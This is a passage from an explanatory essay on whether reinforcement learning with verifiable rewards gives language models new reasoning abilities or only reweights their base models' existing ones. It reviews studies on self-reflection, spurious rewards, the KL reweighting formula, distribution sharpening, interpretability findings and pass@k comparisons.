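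Competitive programmers already use this strategy routinely to find bugs, and call it stress testing. OpenAI's engineers had also built a similar strategy into o1-ioi, which compared programs by their outputs on random inputs. According to a caption in the paper, o3 "partially implements" that hand-designed strategy.

The technique might still be undemonstrated in a narrower sense, if nobody gave o3 worked examples of it during fine-tuning. The paper does not describe o3's training data in enough detail to settle this, and web text almost certainly includes programmers explaining the technique. More plausibly, o3 discovered when to use it. The model runs the check unprompted, often on the problems where a mistake would otherwise be hard to catch.

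### Reflection before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's training cannot have created self-reflection if its base model, V3-Base, already showed it. To check this, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave V3-Base 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt. They looked for self-reflection in the answers using keywords together with a language-model judge, and found a fair amount. One answer contains an "awkward silence", a remark about overthinking and a new attempt. Nearly all the other base models they examined also showed some self-reflection.

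V3-Base presumably picked this up from its pretraining text. That text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base had seen a large amount of written reasoning. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek, in exchanges with referees, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, could not be completely sure of this, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably did not need such examples.

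Those replications are less independent than they sound. Liu and colleagues point out that most of them start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which may have been pretrained on many question-and-answer texts. The dates better support DeepSeek's account. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. The OpenAI answers on those web pages must therefore have come from earlier chatbots, which could demonstrate step-by-step solutions but did not write the long, self-correcting chains of thought typical of reasoning models.

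*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place.

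OLMo-3, a fully open model, picked up the word "wait" from its training text. The word was rare after the first stage of pretraining, at 0.04 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, but rose to 4.03 after a later stage whose data included models' chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, amplifying a habit the model already had.

The best reply is that a behaviour can exist in a base model without being much use there. A base model may occasionally write "wait" because forum posts contain the word, and then repeat the same mistake. Kou and colleagues have some evidence from a panel that labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which version had written them. The panel's labels imply that the share of sentences containing a real revision rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. One of two language-model judges wrongly reported a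 fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, mainly because it counted revisions in the base model that the panel did not. The sample is small, but the result suggests that studies relying on such judges may overstate how much real revision base models do.

The large gains without "wait" need similar caution, because a prompt can make a base model look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt. Reinforcement learning raised its score to about 40%. That is a gain of 7 points over the question alone or 32 points over R1-Zero's prompt, and much of the larger gain is recovery from an unsuitable format. This objection is weaker for R1-Zero itself, because the prompt made its base model, V3-Base, more likely to answer questions.

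### Whether reflection helps

Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same 500 problems and found that it reflected more often than V3-Base, but that reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also argue that some of the growth in length may come from a bias in the algorithm. GRPO, as they describe it, divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.60, each token's share is −0.0006 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but −0.00015 in one of 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not suffer. Answers still lengthened as rewards rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

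d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for aha moments directly. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, saved copies at regular intervals, and collected more than a million chains of thought on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. A language-model judge marked answers in which the model changed its approach partway through. To count as an aha moment on a given problem, a change had to meet three conditions:

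- earlier copies of the model nearly always failed the problem;
- earlier copies rarely changed approach on it;
- attempts with a change of approach succeeded clearly more often than attempts overall.

Such moments were extremely rare. Changes of approach of any kind appeared in only about 6.3% of answers, did not become more common with training, and usually coincided with lower accuracy.

The lower accuracy does not prove that changing approach does harm, because a model is more likely to change approach when an attempt is already going badly. To test whether the change itself does harm, one would have to continue the same unfinished attempt with and without the change and compare the results.

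The training was also much less successful than R1-Zero's. The largest of these models had 8 billion weights, and no run lasted more than 1,000 steps. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles before or after training. If useful reflection appears only after long training of a large model, this experiment would not have detected it. The results are better evidence against treating every "wait" as an insight than against the claim about R1-Zero.

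In another part of the study, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried a model again after its first answer, adding an instruction to reconsider. Doing this when the model had been uncertain raised accuracy on the mathematics test by 8.41 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from having a second try, but the result suggests that these models could benefit from reconsidering and had not learned to do it at the right moments.

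### Learning when to use a habit

Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), asked why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it showed four habits that Llama mostly lacked: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal.

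The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed the habits. After this, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct answers, as long as they displayed the habits.

The researchers prepared demonstrations of the habits and they worked, which counts against the claim that humans could not demonstrate them. But examples with wrong answers are a poor way to teach a model to use the habits successfully. They gave Llama habits to try, and the reward then favoured the attempts in which those habits helped. On this account, a model picks up the habits by imitation and learns when to use them through reinforcement learning.

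Which habits matter probably depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which adapts the list to study other models, drops working backwards as irrelevant to its problems and adds enumeration (a systematic search through the possible cases). Habits are also not the only factor. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B at mathematics until they pretrained it further on mathematical text, which would have supplied knowledge as well as habits.

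In Science News, Kambhampati doubts that a reward for the final answer can teach a model anything about the process, because it reinforces the dead ends in a correct answer along with the useful steps. Researchers can test whether training can nonetheless separate the useful steps from the dead ends.

Kou and colleagues devised a suitable test. They took correct partial solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error inserted. They then had OLMo-3 continue both versions, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. To measure how well the word separates errors from correct steps, they used the statistic

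d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of faulty solutions after which the model writes "wait", F is the same share for correct solutions, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model wrote "wait" equally often after both kinds of solution, d′ would be zero.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error (H) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
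| "Wait" with no error (F) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |

After training, the model interrupted itself more often whether or not there was an error, but the increase was 26.6 percentage points after an error and only 5.5 when there was none. The reward was based on final results and never indicated where an error was, yet training tied the model's use of "wait" more closely to mistakes, as one would expect if it had learned when to check. The evidence comes from a single training run of a model with 7 billion weights, and from inserted errors of one simple kind. It does not show how often the model went on to correct the error.

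Reinforcement learning can also remove a habit that a model learned from demonstrations. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it had stopped using the word completely, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The researchers suspected that the limit on answer length had favoured shorter replies, but the word also practically disappeared when they raised the limit.

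## The case that training only reweights what the base model can do

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning gives a language model no new ability to reason, and only makes the base model's useful outputs more common. This view can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Experiments also support it, since researchers have obtained part of the benefit of RLVR with meaningless rewards, and part of it without training the model.

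### The reweighting formula

The formula comes from a version of RLVR that gives training two aims, to earn reward and to stay close to the base model. For a given problem, let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes the complete answer y, and let q(y) be the probability that the trained model does. Training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model and is zero if the two are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. We can derive the best q in three steps.

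1. The probabilities q(y) must add up to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero: r(y) − β(log[q(y)/p(y)] + 1) − λ = 0.
2. Rearrange to get log[q(y)/p(y)] = r(y)/β − c, where c is the same for every answer.
3. Take exponentials: q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the base model answers correctly with probability P, the trained model does so with probability

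P·e^(1/β) / (P·e^(1/β) + 1 − P).

With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,026.

| Chance of a correct answer, base model | Chance after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 |

Ideal training can make a model nearly certain to solve a problem that its base model solved once in a hundred attempts, but it cannot add a solution that the base model could never produce. The formula also multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so training does not favour one correct strategy over another. If the base model writes an algebraic proof nine times as often as a shorter geometric one, and both are correct, the trained model will keep that ratio.

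### Where the formula stops applying

The last row of the table rarely describes a real model, because the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into token probabilities, never outputs exactly zero.

A very small probability need not be an obstacle either, because developers often choose a much smaller β. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which trains small Qwen and DeepSeek models with GRPO, uses β = 0.001. The factor e^(1/β) is then about 10^434, so an answer with a probability of 10^−400 in the base model would become practically certain. The formula fits GRPO only roughly, since GRPO rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. In practice, no training run would ever sample such an answer, so the real limit is the amount of sampling needed to find rare successes, which the formula leaves out.

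Many training recipes drop the penalty. Xiang Yue reports in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides, that dropping it makes little difference to the results. Without the penalty, any model that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, whichever correct solutions it prefers. The objective no longer ties the trained model to the proportions in which the base model produces those solutions, so which ones it comes to prefer depends on the course of training.

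The most important omission is that the formula treats each problem separately, although all problems share the same weights and training on one can change the model's answers to others. The study of sample difficulty illustrates this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. In one run, on a geometry problem, the model earned its reward by writing the correct final answer with no reasoning. Over 58 steps its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on MATH-500 (the 500 MATH problems used in several of the studies above) fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Another run used a problem whose initial success rate rounded to zero. That rate rose to 99%, and the MATH-500 score rose from 64.0% to 70.2%.

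Any improvement on a test set depends on this kind of spread, because the model earns no reward on test problems. The spread can also do harm. Yue's slides report that after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, between 6.1% and 16% of questions went from right to wrong even as overall scores rose. Chance may explain some of these reversals, but the formula does not cover them, nor does it cover a strategy that a model learns on one set of problems and applies to another. The formula proves that an idealised trainer would only reweight, but whether real training does the same is an empirical question.

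### Rewarding wrong answers and coin tosses

If RLVR mostly brings out what the base model can already do, a much worse reward might also work. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. The study ran GRPO several times, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before RL, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

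| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the ones the base model had given most often. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them were close to the truth, so rewarding them also rewarded mostly sound reasoning. That explanation doesn't work for the coin toss, because GRPO compares rewards within a group, and a coin toss gives correct and incorrect attempts the same reward on average. The ideal formula doesn't help either. If every answer has the same expected reward, the exponential factor cancels out and q equals p, so random rewards should change nothing.

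Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The model would write a program and then predict its output, sometimes correctly to many decimal places. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from plain language to code.

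Other models had no helpful code-writing habit to amplify. Two Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was correct more often without it (61.5% against 39.9%), and nearly all of its improvement came from no longer writing code. Outside the Qwen family, scores mostly stayed flat or fell under the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

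This is a clear case of reweighting, because training on noise cannot have taught Qwen mathematics. Yet by the usual measures, the gain was indistinguishable from that of a successful method. In 2025 Shao and colleagues took their results to support the hypothesis that RLVR triggers latent abilities rather than teaching new ones, at least with the amount of compute used in open-source training. They narrowed their claims in the revised abstract of February 2026, where they warn that their large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers use such rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

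Several of the paper's results show that correct rewards do more than that. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first, then fell as its plain-language reasoning became more accurate. When the researchers withheld reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the correct reward still produced gains. On the 2025 AIME, written after all these models' training cutoffs, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the correct reward was clearly better.

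### Why a random reward could do anything

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on the size of each update. Suppose the cap is 20%. A token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6%. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so the cap never blocks an increase. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the cap blocks some of the decreases for common tokens, so common habits become more common. This helped Qwen2.5-Math because its common habit happened to be a good one.

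When the researchers removed the cap, using three methods, neither the use of code nor accuracy increased over 650 steps. This supports their account, although further runs without the cap varied considerably, and some improved by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it argues that the bias from the cap is too small to carry a useful signal, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. The alternative explanation is that a strong model suffers less damage because it produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Code cannot fully explain the gains either, because in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) uninformative rewards improved a Llama model on two groups of tasks, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

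A third explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the endings, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch a model that has seen the test problems from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On this account, training still amplifies something already in the base model, but it amplifies memory of particular answers rather than skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in well-known problems, which counts against pure recall of answers. But the model stopped using code when they told the same problem through a different story, so what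 it had learned may have been tied to familiar wordings.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked tests. They used two saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model. One came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, which consists mainly of web text, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the second stage, which has more carefully chosen and task-focused data. They gave both copies the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times over.

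| Copy that wrote the rollouts | Copy trained on them | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from identical data, so the gains depend partly on the state of the model being trained, not only on the quality of the rollouts. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The training data therefore contained a cue to do mathematics but no mathematics to learn from. Training on it with random rewards raised the accuracy of a copy of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

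The best runs make the effect look more reliable than it is. A mean gain of 4.5 points alongside a best run of 80% implies that most runs gained little or got worse, and nobody can identify the best run without checking it against correct answers. Still, the best runs suggest that the model had a latent ability to do this arithmetic, one easy enough to bring out that random drift in the weights sometimes did so.

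Mao and colleagues also found that hardly any reward helped early in pretraining. In a later period, correct rewards produced improvement while random ones did little, so the information in the reward evidently accounted for some of the improvement. Random rewards produced large gains only in the second stage. The model's current accuracy also did not indicate how much it could gain. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The second copy may have had a hidden ability that training released, or it may have been better prepared to learn, and these experiments do not show which.

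### How large the gains really were

Criticism of *Spurious Rewards* has focused on the score reported for the model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most significantly under-reported how well the base models perform. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested base model. The usual causes were ordinary testing problems, such as unsuitable sampling settings, limits on answer length, or software that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

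According to Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, the disputed starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 49.4%, against 64.3% in other evaluations. If the higher score is right and the scores after training stay as reported, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Random rewards would then produce less than half the gain from correct rewards, not the three-quarters that the original numbers imply. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because Alibaba's own evaluations put a few solved examples in the prompt.

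The correction weakens the paper's most striking claim, that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones. But it does little to support the claim that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. The base model can score about 15 points higher under better test conditions without any training, which accounts for that much of the apparent learning with both the correct and the random reward. Liu and colleagues' results with R1-Zero's prompt support the same conclusion.

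### Getting the gains without training

The simplest way to show that a model already had an ability is to elicit it without changing the weights. Shao and colleagues forced each model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 36.2% to 60.4%. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, as one would expect if writing code helps only the mathematical models. Even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score considerably.

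A prompt has to name the right habit in advance. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* takes a more general approach, which is to draw answers from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution. Sharpening raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y)^α.

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The reweighting formula gives the same result if the reward for an answer is log p(y), since p(y)·exp(log p(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β), and β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Ideal training would therefore sharpen the model's distribution if the only reward were the model's own confidence.

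Sharpening has to act on whole answers, but a language model's "temperature" setting sharpens one token at a time and takes no account of what comes later. For example, suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to only one answer. With α = 4, sharpening the first token alone favours the first opening by 84% to 16%. Sharpening complete answers favours the second by more than 99 to 1, because its single answer is far more probable than any of the ten. To sample this way, a program has to explore and compare continuations, so it avoids training but uses more computation for each answer.

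Since sharpening uses no checker, it helps only when the base model already assigns correct solutions a higher probability than individual wrong ones. Suppose a problem has one correct solution at 2% and 98 wrong ones at 1% each. With α = 4 the correct solution rises to 14%, and with α = 10 to 91%. If instead the correct solution is at 1% and one of the wrong ones is at 2%, α = 4 pushes the correct solution below 1%. RLVR could still raise it, because the checker would reject the wrong one. So if sharpened sampling matches a trained model on some benchmark, the base model must already have ranked the solutions to most of those problems fairly well. The match would not carry over to problems where the base model assigns a wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one.

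Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers look for a direction in that activity that accompanies some behaviour, such as checking a result, and add a vector along it at chosen moments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* applies steering to a base model and closes part of the gap between it and a reasoning model without changing the weights.

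If steering is enough to make a base model carry out a check or change its approach, the base model could already do those things. But someone still has to decide when to steer. To the extent that the trained model supplies the timing, the experiment depends on the training it was meant to replace, and the more careful supporters of discovery say that timing is exactly what reinforcement learning finds. Steering is therefore good evidence about where the component skills come from, but weaker evidence about the origin of the strategy that arranges them.

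### What changes inside the model

Other researchers have compared models before and after training, token by token or component by component. If training only reweights what the base model can do, the changes should be small and involve parts the base model already uses.

In one such comparison, described in Yue's slides, researchers took a trained model's answer and checked how the base model ranked each token among the possible next tokens. The average shift in rank was small after reinforcement learning and substantial after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on MATH mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of token, including ones irrelevant to the task.

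The finding fits the reweighting view, but the average change per token can be small even when the probability of a whole solution changes greatly. For example, a 1,000-token solution might have 30 points at which the correct next token is the base model's second choice, with a probability of 10%. If the base model is certain of all the other tokens, it writes the complete solution with a probability of 10^−30, so in practice nobody would ever sample it. If training raises the probability of each of the 30 tokens to 90%, the trained model writes the solution about 4% of the time, although the average shift in rank is only 0.03.

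*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the strongest claim on the other side, that training builds new reasoning behaviours which the base model does not possess. Its evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few "features" from a dictionary of 24,576. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers scored the features of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by how selectively each responded to words associated with reasoning, at 29 points between steps 2 and 58 of training. Thirteen features had scores indistinguishable from zero at first and clearly positive scores by the end.

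The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. They start after training has begun, so the comparison leaves out the base model. A feature that scores near zero may still be active but respond equally to reasoning words and other text. The researchers also built the dictionary from the activity of the fully trained model, which favours features that are prominent at the end of training.

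The features are fairly ordinary. One responds to the stock phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, and another to "we can write" before an equation. Others respond to the headings of a structured solution or to verbs such as "test" and "start". These may be signs of a tidier, more methodical style, which could well help, but the base model's training text certainly contained such phrases.

The same study also suggests that new features are a poor guide to new ability. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on easy, medium and hard problems, counting a problem as hard if the base model had failed all eight attempts at it. Training on hard problems produced 35 features that appeared under no other condition, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet training on hard problems raised the average score on five benchmarks only from 30.9 to 31.9, while training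 on medium problems raised the score to 38.1. Many of the features strengthened by the hard problems responded to surface details, such as the letters that label points in a diagram.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is about to write. They identified the heads that contribute most to the model's output on a given problem, and compared this "circuit" before and after training. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced many emergent heads, most of which lasted until the end of training. GRPO produced only a few at a time, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated.

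The emergent attention heads that Park and colleagues report are closer to evidence for reweighting than against it. Training does not add heads to a model, so an emergent head is an existing one with a new or larger role. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways. They link this to the pass@k results of Yang Yue and colleagues, which suggest that the base model limits what training can achieve.

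They also tested the heads by changing them in the base model. Amplifying a set of GRPO's emergent heads by 30% raised the model's MATH score from 56 to 60 but lowered its scores on two harder competitions. Halving the same heads cut its 2024 AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, so the base model was already relying on them to some extent, though the drop amounts to only three of 30 problems. Halving them also raised the MATH score to 63, more than amplifying them did, which makes it hard to regard them as general-purpose reasoning heads.

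The pattern differed in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and was weaker at mathematics. GRPO brought in many more heads in this model, spread over the early and middle layers, so the result looked more like supervised fine-tuning. Park and colleagues cautiously suggest that GRPO can sharpen a circuit in a model that already does mathematics fairly well, but has to improve a broader set of skills in one that does not.

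## What repeated sampling shows about the limits of the base model

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, sampling the base model many times should also produce those solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yang Yue et al., 2025) tested this and found that base models, given enough attempts, usually solved more problems than the same models did after reinforcement learning. Many researchers concluded that the base model sets the limit of what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can achieve, but others dispute what the test measures.

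### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues plotted pass@k against k for pairs of models, one before reinforcement learning and one after. For mathematics, the earlier model had only been pretrained. These pairs included Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Other research groups had trained the later models, mostly with GRPO. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. For programming, and for mathematics problems with pictures, the earlier models had already been fine-tuned.

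Both models of a pair received the same prompt, with no solved examples. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. If c of n answers are correct, they estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer, and it varies less than the result of drawing k answers once.

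With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As k grew, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook the trained models' somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

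After training, the model reliably solves problem A but no longer solves problem B. It scores eight times as high as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher once each model gets 18 attempts.

On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly two dozen problems. Two strong trained models also fell behind their base models as k grew, despite starting nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME. They were Oat-Zero-7B, from Liu and colleagues' work on R1-Zero, and DAPO-32B, which was trained with an open-source recipe similar to GRPO. The curves for programming and visual problems were similar.

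Training makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts add little, but this explains only part of why the trained model falls behind the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it improved slightly at large k but still trailed the base model.

The base model overtakes the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. On MATH-500, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model even at 256 attempts, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against 96.2%. On Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six led by up to 0.6 points. These margins are tiny, and longer training reversed the GRPO model's lead. Between steps 150 and 450, its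 pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

### Whether the base model reasoned or guessed

A model can give the correct answer to a mathematics problem without solving it, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

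Yue and colleagues therefore checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. For the 2024 AIME, they first discarded 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without writing any reasoning. The base model solved seven of the remaining hard problems. Five had a sound chain of thought, one did not, and one was unclear. The trained model solved six, four of them with a sound chain of thought.

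What counts as sound is partly a matter of judgement, as one of their published examples shows. In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and everyone owns a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three, and the problem asks how many own all four. The four holdings add up to 2,024, so the number X who own everything satisfies

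900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X,

which gives X = 73. The base model reaches this equation after two failed attempts, but adds the holdings up to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then works out 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two slips of 100 cancel, and the answer is right. The model had a good strategy, which is what matters for the question of discovery, but a strict marker would fail the solution that the paper presents as correct.

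Programming problems give firmer evidence. A program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so guessing cannot be the main cause of the crossing on these problems.

The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a group of programming problems for which the paper lists results, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The starting model had also solved 19 of those 20.

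Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the reasoning paths the trained models use already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)).

Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text, and it is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. The researchers chose two AIME problems at random, sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were not unusual outputs for the base model.

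This evidence is too limited to support the claim. It comes from only two problems, and both perplexity and the average shift in token rank can hide a few decisive steps. A single step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%, so an answer can have low perplexity even if the model would almost never generate it.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's outputs, and the resulting model scored well above its base model at every k. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR cannot. The result shows that pass@k at large k can rise well above the base model's. But R1 was itself trained with extensive reinforcement learning, starting from a model nearly a hundred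 times larger than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison shows that a small model gained more from R1's worked solutions than from its own trials. It does not show how much of what the small model learned from those solutions came from R1's reinforcement learning.

### Problems gained and lost

An average score can hide changes on individual problems, because a model that gained ten and lost ten would have the same pass@k as before. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the starting and trained models problem by problem. In the current revision, a problem is preserved if both models solve it at least once within the sampling budget, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does.

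Wu and colleagues' main example is ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It started as a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs. It then went through prolonged training with GRPO, with several additions meant to keep it exploring. For example, the training penalises the model for straying from a reference model, and that reference model was periodically updated. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per problem in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other benchmarks. For OLMo-2-1B, they drew 256 and tested only mathematics.

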